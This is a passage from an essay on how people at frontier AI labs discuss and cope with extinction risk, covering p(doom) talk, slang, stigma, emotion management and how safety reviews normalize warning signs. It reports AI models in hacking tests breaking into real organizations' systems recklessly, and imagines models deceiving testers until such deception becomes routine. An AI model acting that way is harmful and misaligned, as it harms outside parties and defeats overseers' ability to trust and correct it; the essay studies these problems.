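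One employee told Roose that he often had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Another, over lunch, put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 20%. Some compared themselves to Oppenheimer, and a history of the Manhattan Project was popular reading. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said nobody had set out to create this mood. He said many new employees arrived sceptical of long-term dangers and became concerned when they saw how quickly the systems were improving.

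Anthropic built a version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back because employees feared misuse. Yet a leaked fundraising document suggested that the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best models then available. When Roose asked about this, Amodei gave three arguments, including a version of the replacement argument.

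Roose writes that he came to find the company's anxiety reassuring. His reaction is understandable, since frightened engineers seem likely to be careful, but it suggests that talking about danger could make people feel safer, including the staff themselves. Roose also found that many of the staff believed researchers could solve alignment, and he noted that a 20% chance of doom leaves an 80% chance of no doom. The staff may have shown him more dread than they showed one another, because the company had invited him, they knew he was a reporter, and their reputation for caution helped them with lawmakers.

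By September 2026, the same kind of remark had a far larger audience. An unnamed employee had given Roose an estimate over lunch, but Hubinger posted his own under his name, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took the post for either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. The way people talked about timing had also changed. In 2023, Kaplan said some of his colleagues thought AI as capable as a college-educated person was perhaps five to ten years away. Three years later, Coxon told WIRED that colleagues were calling the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026).

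Some Anthropic staff evidently remained outspoken as the company grew. It is harder to tell how the mood in the office changed, because the sources differ. Roose spent weeks there and sat in on meetings, while the 2026 accounts come from a few people who chose to speak.

### P(doom) as a way of speaking

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes p(doom) as a wry name for estimates of extinction risk. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it has become a serious metric among researchers, policymakers and industry leaders, although there is no standard method for calculating it. People also differ in what they count as "doom". Amodei once gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization, a range that covered both failures of the AI itself and harm done by people, organizations and states. Sources can also report different numbers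 for the same person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, while Axios lists him at 10% to 20%.

Talk about P(doom) can work like small talk about the weather in Bygdaby. Two engineers can exchange estimates of 10% and 30% over lunch and go back to work without having to say what anyone should do about such a risk. The wry name makes the exchange easier, and so does the vagueness, because nobody can show that an estimate is wrong. Axios calls this way of speaking a probabilistic dialect and explains that, inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Read that way, the number is much easier to live with than a literal one-in-ten chance that everyone dies.

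A number also lets people compare this danger with others, which a word like "serious" does not. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites a design target in commercial aviation of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A decade has about 88,000 hours, so a 10% risk of extinction over that time averages more than one chance in a million per hour. This is over a thousand times the aviation target, and the risk falls on everyone alive. Navaie offers the target only as an analogy, because AI has no record of past disasters from which to calculate such a figure. But any stated p(doom) makes the comparison possible, and in September 2026 millions of people outside the labs made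 it.

The number can dull an engineer's sense of the danger, depending on whether they use it to make decisions. An engineer who can say what evidence would raise their estimate, and at what level they would stop working on capabilities, is using it that way. But if someone has given the same figure for three years while the systems changed completely, they may just be reciting it.

Published safety research shows a similar gap between admitting uncertainty and acting on it. Navaie found that nine of ten alignment papers discussed their limitations or the remaining risk in some depth. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. This was a pilot study, and Navaie classified the papers alone, so the exact proportions mean little. Still, an independent check can take another team months, far longer than the hour an author needs to write a paragraph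 on limitations.

### Jokes and slang

Roose heard Anthropic staff refer to "x-risk", short for existential risk, and to the Shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In a popular meme, the monster wears a smiley-face mask, which represents the friendly manner a chatbot learns in training. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that she pays attention to such memes because they act as a "release valve" for things people feel they cannot say.

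A joke could relieve a frightened team's fear enough for them to keep working, as Cohn thought derision did for nuclear strategists. But the Shoggoth is also a good summary of the alignment problem. A chatbot's pleasant behaviour is little evidence of what it would do in other circumstances, and an engineer has to understand this to get the joke. People with a picture of the problem on their office wall may find it harder to forget than people who have only read a paper about it.

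Jokes can also keep a danger in people's minds and change what they do. Sun's interviewer suggested that much of the bleak talk in Silicon Valley was posturing and edgy humour. Sun agreed that most people don't literally believe in a "permanent underclass", but fear of it still drew some of them to the labs, where they helped build the technology.

"Crunch time" is similarly ambiguous. In software companies, a crunch is the period of long hours before a release, so the phrase makes a threat to humanity sound like a deadline, and people naturally respond to a deadline by working harder. It also implies that the project will be finished and the team will rest. "Endgame", which comes from chess, likewise suggests an ending that the players survive. But both expressions convey that time is short, which a calmer phrase like "the transition to advanced AI" does not. Coxon repeated "crunch time"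 as a warning after he had quit. His report is the only evidence that his colleagues used the phrase, and it doesn't show what they concluded from it.

### Softer words in public

Coxon reports private fear, but executives' public statements vary in tone. In an old blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Sam Altman wrote that a powerful AI might not care about people either way and could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. Sun observes that executives such as Altman have more recently been saying they want AI to be a tool, not a replacement for people. She doubts that this will persuade anyone, because the old statements are still on record and the public sees the change as flip-flopping. OpenAI's leaders were using frightening language again in September 2026.

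Mild public language can be a form of interpretive denial, as "moderate physical pressure" was in Cohen's example. A speaker who repeats it often enough may also come to believe it. But some of the difference between public and private language may have an innocent explanation. If outsiders hear "10%" as a firm prediction and insiders hear it as an admission of ignorance, a speaker who avoids the number in public may be trying to prevent a misunderstanding. Deliberately choosing softer words for the public may be dishonest, but it requires being aware of the danger, which counts against the idea that these speakers have hidden it from themselves.

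In at least one case, an AI company replaced a mild account of its models' behaviour with a harsher one. During tests of their hacking ability, some of Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' computer systems because the company had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic first said the models appeared to believe these systems were part of the simulation. On September 9, 2026, according to Gonzales, it withdrew this explanation as too strong, said the models had discounted signs that they were on the real internet, and described some of their behaviour as reckless. The first account may have been an honest mistake. It was convenient for Anthropic, but the company corrected it in public.

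### How "doomer" became an insult

A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to end in disaster. Sun has written that it is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She told 80,000 Hours that the many small factions there mostly agree that technological progress is good and produced past growth and prosperity. People who want faster AI development turned "doomer" into something close to a slur against people who want to slow or regulate it. In their telling, a doomer is a pessimist without ambition who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have used the word in politics, and Sun thinks they have convinced many conservatives that AI safety is a form of "woke" regulation.

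Calling someone a doomer replaces an argument about AI with a judgment of their character. If colleagues use the label for an engineer who says the risk is 20%, the engineer has to prove that they are not a gloomy person instead of hearing reasons why the risk is lower. Zerubavel described similar treatment of people who break a silence, and it fits the preference for optimism that Norgaard found in Bygdaby.

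Sun worries most about the effect on careers. Skilled AI researchers are so scarce that the choices of a few young people matter, and she thinks the label steers some of them away from safety work. She thinks the same of what she calls vice signalling, the fashion for founding companies that sound harmful. Examples include Mechanize, which advertises that it will automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything."

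Sun says the stigma is strongest among investors and startup founders and weaker at the AI labs, where many people are doomers themselves. She says technical safety research also keeps its prestige, partly because famous scientists such as Hinton support it and partly because companies find it hard to sell a misaligned product. She worries more about people in policy, academia and journalism, who earn less and whose colleagues may mock them for taking extinction seriously.

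Sun offers no figures for how many people changed their plans because of the label, and some evidence points the other way. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles who studies the AI safety community, said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that students were forming campus groups and asking for courses on alignment, and that safety work was no longer short of money. She added that people who wanted to halt AI development were not particularly well funded. If both are right, a young researcher can respectably try to make AI safer, but suffers for saying that companies should stop building it.

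### Who feels free to criticize

*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examines what employees feel able to say about the ethics of AI in front of colleagues. The study was about AI ethics in general, including privacy, fairness and lost jobs, and not about extinction.

The 16 participants belonged to four existing teams. Two were from an American technology company, one was from a European streaming company, and one was a group of activists who campaigned against police and prison technology. Each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game called What Could Go Wrong? A player might draw a card for autonomous food delivery and have to imagine what would happen during a plague of locusts. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually, for about half an hour each, and asked how the game differed from discussions at work.

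Employees said the cheerful mood at work made it harder to criticize. One described company meetings where someone presented a new technology while colleagues filled the screen with thumbs-up symbols. Another had heard that she was too negative, and was saving her objections for the subjects she cared about most. Employees also learned which concerns were "out of scope". Widder and colleagues point out that this phrase means the team won't discuss a concern or act on it, not that the concern is wrong. Employees could usually raise questions about how to build a product, but usually not about whether to build it.

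How freely people spoke also depended on their audience. Several were more open when their manager was absent, although one team that played with its manager reported no difficulty. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken herself. Others avoided criticizing colleagues' projects because they might want to work with those colleagues later.

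The game removed many of these restraints because it had no real consequences. When one team drew a card about random crashes, a man revealed that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. His teammates built physical systems and often discussed safety with him, but he had never told them. An employee who had run similar exercises said people talked freely about imaginary systems but became defensive "the minute you start talking about their projects." Widder and colleagues therefore doubt that such games change products directly, though the games may help critics find allies.

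People may discuss superintelligence freely for the same reason. An engineer can describe in detail how some future AI might seize power without criticizing anything a colleague did this week. If so, people should become more guarded as the discussion gets closer to their own team's work. Widder and colleagues warn against applying their results to new settings without further study, and their participants mostly did research or ethics work at companies that were not racing to build superintelligence. Extinction may also be harder to dismiss as out of scope at a frontier lab, because leaders raise it themselves.

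### A community built around the danger

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began their study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to projects on the long-term future. They wanted to know how the community that worries about existential risk from AI grows and holds together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines how the community recruits people through web forums and career advice, forecasts AI progress, does safety research, and runs prize competitions. Ahmed also interviewed members of the community.

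The study concludes that several overlapping groups had become a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The community's social life and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from an organization in the same network, take a job at a lab, and then read and write about safety on the forums where the community began. Ahmed told Overthink that people on these forums felt such urgency that they built on one another's work without waiting for peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's drawbacks by leaving it, but may have lost some of its strengths.

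This community gives people a place to talk about their fears and be taken seriously, which the residents Norgaard studied in Bygdaby did not have. Ahmed thought such a place was one of the main things its members wanted, and she found most of the people she interviewed very earnest. Someone who would otherwise have worried alone, as the weapons scientists at Livermore did, can find thousands of people who share the worry and will help them build a career around it.

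But belonging can also be a reason to stay that has little to do with the danger. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalls people wearing clothes with the logo of effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of the community grew, while telling her that they liked its members but did not accept all of its ideas. Someone whose friends, flatmates and employers all belong to the same network may discuss doom simply as a way of spending time with friends, and could find it hard to say that the network's favourite labs should close.

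Ahmed thinks the community avoids a different subject, namely what everyone would lose if its fears were mistaken. She says its leading figures never have to discuss the money, time and careers they might have wasted. It is fair to ask them about this, but she is not neutral, because she regards much of the alarm about extinction as hype. Her study covers people in universities, charities and government as well as companies, and is mainly about those who work on safety, so it reveals little about how capabilities researchers at a lab talk to one another.

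### Which subjects are open and which are awkward

People at frontier labs can talk openly about how likely a catastrophe is and how it might happen. Roose's visit, the 2026 interviews and the posts by Anthropic staff all support this, and nobody seems to dispute it. It is less clear whether people avoid subjects closer to their own conduct, such as stopping, resigning, or a colleague's share of the responsibility.

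AI developers can now talk openly about stopping, and perhaps they always could. Amodei answered Roose's question about it in 2023, Karnofsky and Carlsmith have discussed when Anthropic should halt, and many lab employees signed the petition about slowing down. But most of this discussion is about companies slowing down together, which requires nothing of an individual engineer until the companies or governments agree. Karnofsky and Carlsmith are also well known, and their jobs involve thinking about such questions, so a junior engineer who asked in a planning meeting whether the next training run should happen at all might get a different response.

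There is less evidence about resigning. Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's warning but stayed in their jobs. Their support suggests that a person can leave Anthropic over its risks without becoming an outcast. It does not show whether those who stay can comfortably ask one another why. Formal limits on what staff may say could also keep them quiet, and outsiders might mistake their silence for embarrassment.

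The evidence that people avoid discussing a colleague's responsibility comes mostly from Widder and colleagues, who studied other companies and other harms. The idea is still plausible. Most researchers in the UCL survey accepted in principle that AI's creators are responsible for what it does, but agreeing with that in a survey is much easier than telling a colleague who has just made training 10% more efficient that it applies to them.

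To settle this, someone would have to watch ordinary meetings at a lab, as Norgaard did in Bygdaby. Roose came closest to doing so. He overheard staff planning the launch of Claude 2 ask what would happen if too many users overloaded the servers, or if the chatbot threatened someone and embarrassed the company. Extinction came up at lunch and in interviews. This is what one would expect if people at a lab could talk about the danger almost anywhere except where they decide what to build. It is only a hint, though, because a launch meeting has to deal with servers and nobody thought Claude 2 would end the world.

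## How do AI developers manage their fear and guilt?

Someone who discusses human extinction over lunch still has to concentrate on work that afternoon. Hochschild's term for the effort involved is "emotion management". Nobody appears to have published a study of it among frontier lab staff, so most of the evidence comes from people in comparable positions, especially climate scientists and those who work on reducing catastrophic risks.

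### Climate scientists who set their feelings aside

Climate scientists spend their careers on a danger they understand better than most people but cannot remove by themselves. In *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain*, Head and Harada (2017) studied how a sample of climate scientists in Australia managed their emotions about climate change. The scientists emphasized dispassion, suppressed painful feelings, used humour and switched off from work.

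Climate scientists in Australia distanced themselves from their emotions partly to protect themselves and their families, and partly because the norms of science favour detachment. According to Lancaster University (2018), scientists who bring emotion into their research reports risk their reputation for credibility and objectivity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change acknowledged in 2014 that emotion affects how people perceive risk, but its own report was unemotional. Australia's climate deniers added to the pressure, presumably because they could use any sign of distress to portray a scientist as biased. AI researchers who sound frightened run a similar risk, since others may dismiss them as doomers.

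Suppressing their feelings helped the scientists persevere, but Head and Harada concluded that people need to acknowledge and discuss anxiety, fear and loss. Suppression may impair judgment. Lancaster University cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who found that people whose brain injuries prevent them from feeling emotions struggle to make decisions. Putting fear aside for an afternoon is very different from having such an injury, but feelings direct attention, and someone who always suppresses a fear may stop noticing what caused it.

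The people of Bygdaby also kept painful feelings away, and Norgaard thought this helped them avoid responding to climate change. A similar habit made it easier for the Australian scientists to keep studying it. So people can suppress a feeling without being in implicatory denial. Suppressing it helps them continue with whatever they are doing. That is reassuring in the case of climate scientists, whose work does little to warm the planet, but a capabilities researcher who keeps working makes the feared technology more powerful.

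### Guilt about not doing enough

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field. They were trying to reduce some great harm, so they do not represent AI developers in general.

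Few respondents showed signs of a clinical disorder, but most found the work psychologically difficult. The most common complaint was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Only 22% chose fear of death, their own or other people's. About half (52%) said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

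People in many demanding jobs would give similar answers, and jobs at frontier labs are demanding. TechSpot reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the BBC that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Someone who works 90 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has about three hours a day left for everything else. That schedule would be exhausting even for someone unaware of existential risk, and it leaves little time to think about the risk. Without a comparison group from another high-pressure field, we can't tell from Greenberg's figures how much of the strain comes from the danger and how much from the hours.

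Guilt about not doing enough can be mixed with other motives. One respondent wrote that the world's needs are effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough." Rodriguez described a similar feeling and admitted that it was mixed with wanting people to admire her and a sense that she might be one of the few who could make a difference. Greenberg said that he likes to feel special too, but he imagined three people knocking one another over to be the one who saves a drowning child. He was talking about individuals, but his example could also describe several labs racing to be the one that builds AI safely.

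Working harder temporarily relieves guilt about doing too little. But a capabilities researcher might feel guilty about the effects of the work itself, and working harder would then add to those effects. People can also confuse the two kinds of guilt. For example, an engineer who believes that her lab must win the AI race for everyone's sake can treat her discomfort about the race as a reason to work longer hours.

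### Why starting work can be calming

People react to these risks in different ways. Rodriguez recalled feeling a kind of high at first, because the ideas were as interesting as a good science fiction novel and she had found something important to work on. Therapists who mostly treat people in this field told her that the excitement can give way to a constant low-grade state of emergency, in which patients compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down. One survey respondent alternated between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating." Others lose hope, and 29% reported depression or hopelessness.

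Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple of them complained that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg thinks people feel more hopeful when they can do something worthwhile. He compared this with behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients resume activities they used to enjoy without first deciding whether anything matters.

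This could matter at AI labs because acting can bring relief whether or not it works. A researcher who joins a lab to make AI safer might feel better within a week, long before they could have made anything safer. Gusterson thought nuclear tests calmed weapons designers in a similar way. Feeling calmer is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has chosen the right job, though they could easily mistake it for good evidence. Greenberg's survey may also exaggerate how often the work helps people feel better, since those it made miserable may have left the field before the survey.

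### Advice on how much fear to feel

In a summary of the episode, Rodriguez (2026) asks how much fear is appropriate for someone who believes that AI or a pandemic could wipe out humanity. Greenberg rejects the answer "as much as possible", though it can seem like the only reasonable one, because fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action and wears them down if it lasts for months. He borrowed a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, who asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear down a long way, but not to zero.

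Greenberg also advises people to pick a few trusted sources of news and ignore the rest. He subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day. He thinks constant checking often keeps anxiety going, even though it can feel like facing the danger. He has a friend who is terrified of flying and studies the weather forecast before every trip. The friend flies regularly but never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe for people who check the weather. Rodriguez pointed out that existential risks, unlike flying, really are dangerous. She still agreed with the advice, because reading every update about AI doesn't make anyone safer either.

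Greenberg distinguishes accepting a danger from denying it. A patient with a probably fatal illness might insist that everything will magically work out, which could keep them from taking effective action. Another patient might accept that they will probably die and still do everything possible to survive. He recommends the second patient's attitude to people who fear extinction. Unlike a therapist who treats ordinary anxiety, he doesn't ask them to reconsider the evidence, because most of them have already thought about it a great deal and concluded that the problem is real.

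This is sensible advice for people who are already doing what they think they should. The dial is less useful to people who are unsure, because they would use it to choose the amount of fear that helps them reach their goals, when the fear may be a reason to change those goals. An engineer who dreads what her team is building might well get more done with less dread. But Greenberg's idea of acceptance includes fighting the danger, so an engineer who accepted the risk and did nothing to reduce it would not be following his advice.

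The therapists told Rodriguez that some patients could no longer relate well to close friends because they disagreed on questions like these. Her example was whether it is acceptable to work on safety at a company such as OpenAI. Greenberg suggested asking what motivates the friend, who is probably trying to help and simply disagrees about the facts. This advice is kind, and its assumption about the friend is often true. But if everyone in a social circle follows it, people who work at labs may seldom hear from a friend that they are doing something wrong.

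Counselling seems to help many of these people. Of the coping methods they had tried, respondents were most likely to call therapy, medication and talking to friends and family helpful.

### Children, savings and houses in the country

People's personal plans might be better evidence of what they believe than the probabilities they state. The therapists say their patients struggle with whether to have children and whether to save for retirement. Rodriguez chose to have a child, and said she had to grieve for the part of herself that wanted to work 80-hour weeks instead.

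Such choices are hard to interpret, but they are not a sign of denial. Someone who fears extinction may save for old age because they think survival is more likely, or have a child because they think a life with an uncertain future is still worth starting.

Some lab employees have reportedly made more unusual plans. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) summarizes Coxon's BBC interview, given a few days after he resigned. He described colleagues quietly preparing for trouble, including some who were thinking of buying rural property because they expected instability soon.

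A house in the country could help during a long cyberattack or a breakdown of public order, but it would be useless against an AI that killed everyone. People considering one may fear these milder disasters as well as extinction. Or they may have turned from a problem they can't solve to a smaller one they can, as residents did in Bygdaby. Either way, they have accepted that the danger has consequences for their own lives, even if they keep doing the same work. Buying a house and continuing the work can be consistent, because an engineer can buy a house without anyone's agreement but can't stop the race alone.

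Direct evidence about how frontier lab staff handle their feelings is very thin. Coxon had just resigned in protest and was describing other people's fears. The employee who told Roose about losing sleep was only one person. The employees who described 90-hour weeks were discussing their workload, not extinction. None of this shows how common fear is, and it shows even less about guilt.

### Fatigue among people who work on AI bias

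Trying to act on their principles can also wear employees out. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about social bias in AI systems, such as hiring software that treats some groups unfairly. The practitioners described organizations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. They often had to justify spending time on fairness when their colleagues were worried about deadlines, budgets and performance targets. Their intention to design responsibly weakened over time, as policies stayed vague and development moved quickly.

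A person who has to win the same argument on every project may eventually stop making it, even though they still believe it. To an outsider, this moral fatigue, as one might call it, would look much like implicatory denial. But a tired person might start arguing again if their employer gave them time and authority, whereas someone avoiding the subject might find another reason to put it off. Many of the practitioners wanted regulation for this reason, and thought it would align technical work with social responsibility.

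The comparison with extinction risk works only in part. A biased hiring system harms people now, and its developers can measure the harm and try to correct it. Nobody can check in the same way whether a safety measure has lowered the risk of extinction. The practitioners also mostly wanted better versions of products they were willing to build, while some people at frontier labs think nobody should build superintelligence yet. That objection is harder to raise with an employer, and a person might give up on it sooner.

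### Three reasons to look calm

Researchers may calm themselves so they can work on the danger, as the Australian climate scientists did, or so they can ignore it. Others may stay frightened but act calm so that colleagues don't think less of them. At a lab where people take worry as a sign of seriousness, researchers might instead show more fear than they feel in order to fit in.

The same technique can serve any of these purposes. Suppose three engineers stop talking about AI after six in the evening. The first tests models for signs of deception, and the break helps her sleep better and notice more the next day. The second has heard about a worrying result in the system he is training and does not want to know the details. The third thinks about the danger as much as ever but keeps it to herself because her manager told her she seemed anxious. A flatmate could not tell their motives from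 their behaviour, and the engineers may not be sure of them either. Motives can also overlap. The first engineer might also be glad to have an evening without wondering whether her tests mainly help the company release its products sooner.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to observe what people do once they are calm. A good time would be the week after a safety test goes badly. Someone who stays calm to work on the danger should be able to explain what the result means, and should change their plans if it is serious enough. Someone who stays calm to ignore the danger might follow AI news closely but avoid that result, or agree that it matters but postpone every decision until after the next release. To find out who was pretending, the researcher could compare what people say in meetings with what they write in a private diary.

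Following people from before they join a lab would also help, because some may have had no fear to manage. For example, researchers cannot tell from composure alone whether the OpenAI staff whom Coxon criticized suppressed their fear or never felt any.

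## Which workplace structures make it easier to continue?

An engineer has less fear to manage if handling the danger seems to be someone else's job, or if reviewers have already approved the next step. A workplace can therefore make it easier to continue even when nobody is trying to deceive themselves. Most arrangements that could have this effect exist for good reasons.

The best guide to the effects of these structures is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", an umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. The studies mostly covered older, predictive AI, and the review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. It therefore documents what happens in much of the industry, but applying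 its findings to extinction risk at frontier labs requires inference.

### Safety teams and the division of labor

Frontier labs have safety teams that work alongside the capabilities teams. An engineer who makes training more efficient can reasonably expect the safety team to deal with the consequences, and a safety researcher can reasonably think that executives decide what to build. Both know about the danger, but neither has to treat it as a reason to change their own work.

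Separating safety work from product work also has benefits. Alignment is difficult enough to need full-time specialists, and people whose job is to look for problems may find more of them than people trying to finish a product. But specialists can't always act on what they find. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 after long disagreements with the company's leaders about its priorities. According to Fortune (2024), he accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products." OpenAI then created a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman.

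#### How engineers pass responsibility along

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought that dealing with the harm was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

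Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer can use a part without knowing how it works, which saves time and makes large projects possible. Problems arise when people treat their relations with colleagues, customers and the public the same way.

Interviewees who worked far from any finished product saw harm as a general problem of AI. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who built machine translation demos knew that translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know this too and thought the client was ultimately responsible. People closer to the users also passed responsibility along. The technical lead of a company that sold virtual reality services to the defense industry was glad that program managers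 dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

This is close to implicatory denial, since the engineers accepted that harm was possible but not that it required anything of them. This attitude was also tied to their role. One man worked on a general-purpose AI framework, and when people outside work asked if he was helping drones to kill people, he felt he could not say no. Widder and Nafus conclude that developers can recognize harm once they step outside their role as engineers.

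Some interviewees wanted more responsibility than their employers gave them. One learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. Another interviewee inspected videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. The client wanted software that would track the workers' movements and could count a rest as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. She may have been the only person on the team who watched the videos, so the division of labor may have protected her colleagues from knowing what made her uncomfortable.

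#### Does this happen at frontier labs?

The interviewees often worked in long chains of companies, where they never met the people who would use their code. A frontier lab trains and sells its own models, so its engineers have fewer strangers to pass responsibility to. If the danger is that the model escapes control, they can't plausibly leave it to the customer. They can still leave it to the safety team, the executives or the government.

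Other authors make similar claims about organizations in general. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility, it can become so diluted that nobody is answerable for a bad result. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible work. These works add little independent evidence, because both draw on existing literature and *No One to Blame* cites Widder and Nafus for its claim about diluted responsibility.

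Companies often give responsible AI work too few resources. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that it gets less priority than other AI development. Companies assign engineers to building models first, and the teams that check for harm are often badly understaffed. An engineer who leaves a worry to one of these teams may therefore be leaving it to people who have no time to address it. The review does not settle whether frontier labs are better or worse in this respect.

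### Frameworks, thresholds and reviews

Safety frameworks turn a general fear into questions that people can answer. An engineer who has no idea whether AI will kill everyone can still find out whether a model passed a test. A lab lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each ability, tests new models against it, and specifies the protections needed for any model that crosses it.

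A safety review is useful because it forces a lab to collect evidence and gives staff a recognized occasion to object. But people may take a completed review as a sign that they can stop worrying, even about dangers the tests did not cover.

#### How NASA got used to warning signs

The most influential study of this problem concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36 degrees.

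The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she learned from records in the National Archives that they had followed their procedures. Gas had damaged O-rings on flights before the Challenger disaster. Engineers could inspect the rings only after the shuttle returned, and they then worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

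Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why engineers did not recognize the warnings at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, suggesting that the repair had worked. Others were weak, because they arose in such unusual conditions that engineers did not expect them to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance.

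NASA had a formal process for catching such mistakes, a four-level Flight Readiness Review in which participants were supposed to challenge the engineers' assessments. But senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, so each finding that the damage was safe became the basis for the next. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and nobody was hiding the problem, but the organization's structure obscured how serious it was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Staff who had followed all the rules were also more confident, because they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

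NASA also had safety staff, but they relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. After the accident, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with authority over all of NASA's safety work. NASA created an office but did not give it that authority, and the local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Insulating foam had struck shuttles for years, and NASA had got used to that too. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and seven more astronauts died.

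#### What this could look like at an AI lab

NASA's staff gradually came to believe that the danger from the O-rings was small, so they were not in implicatory denial about it. The same could happen at an AI lab. Suppose a model deceives its testers. Engineers retrain it, and the next version deceives testers less often, so the fix seems to have worked. Another model misbehaves only in a strange scenario that nobody expects to see again. After several releases, every report on a new model describes some deception, and readers notice only whether there is more than last time.

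The comparison is limited because Vaughan studied disasters, so her cases are not evidence of how often organizations accept an anomaly and turn out to be right. Engineers who stopped work for every anomaly would never launch anything. NASA grounded the shuttle when it found a problem that clearly threatened a flight, such as a cracked fuel duct, and AI companies have likewise paused work after alarming incidents. NASA misjudged ambiguous problems that did not seem serious enough to justify missing a deadline.

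Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a company is drifting from its safety commitments or revising them as it learns. The first version, published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to define each level before it trained models at the level below, and to plan ahead for a possible pause. Later versions dropped both commitments. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under the level three protections, Anthropic also narrowed those protections so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Critics say the company did not acknowledge these changes openly enough.

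All three changes loosened the policy, and Anthropic made the last one just as the requirement was about to apply, as one would expect if people were adjusting the threshold to fit the product. The changes could also have an innocent explanation, because Anthropic wrote the first version before anyone had much experience with such policies, and it would be foolish to keep a rule that turned out to be impractical. To show that it wasn't fitting the threshold to the product, Anthropic would need to explain what it had learned about the danger that made the original protection unnecessary, and not just say that the protection was expensive or that competitors lacked it.

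#### When staff only fill in the form

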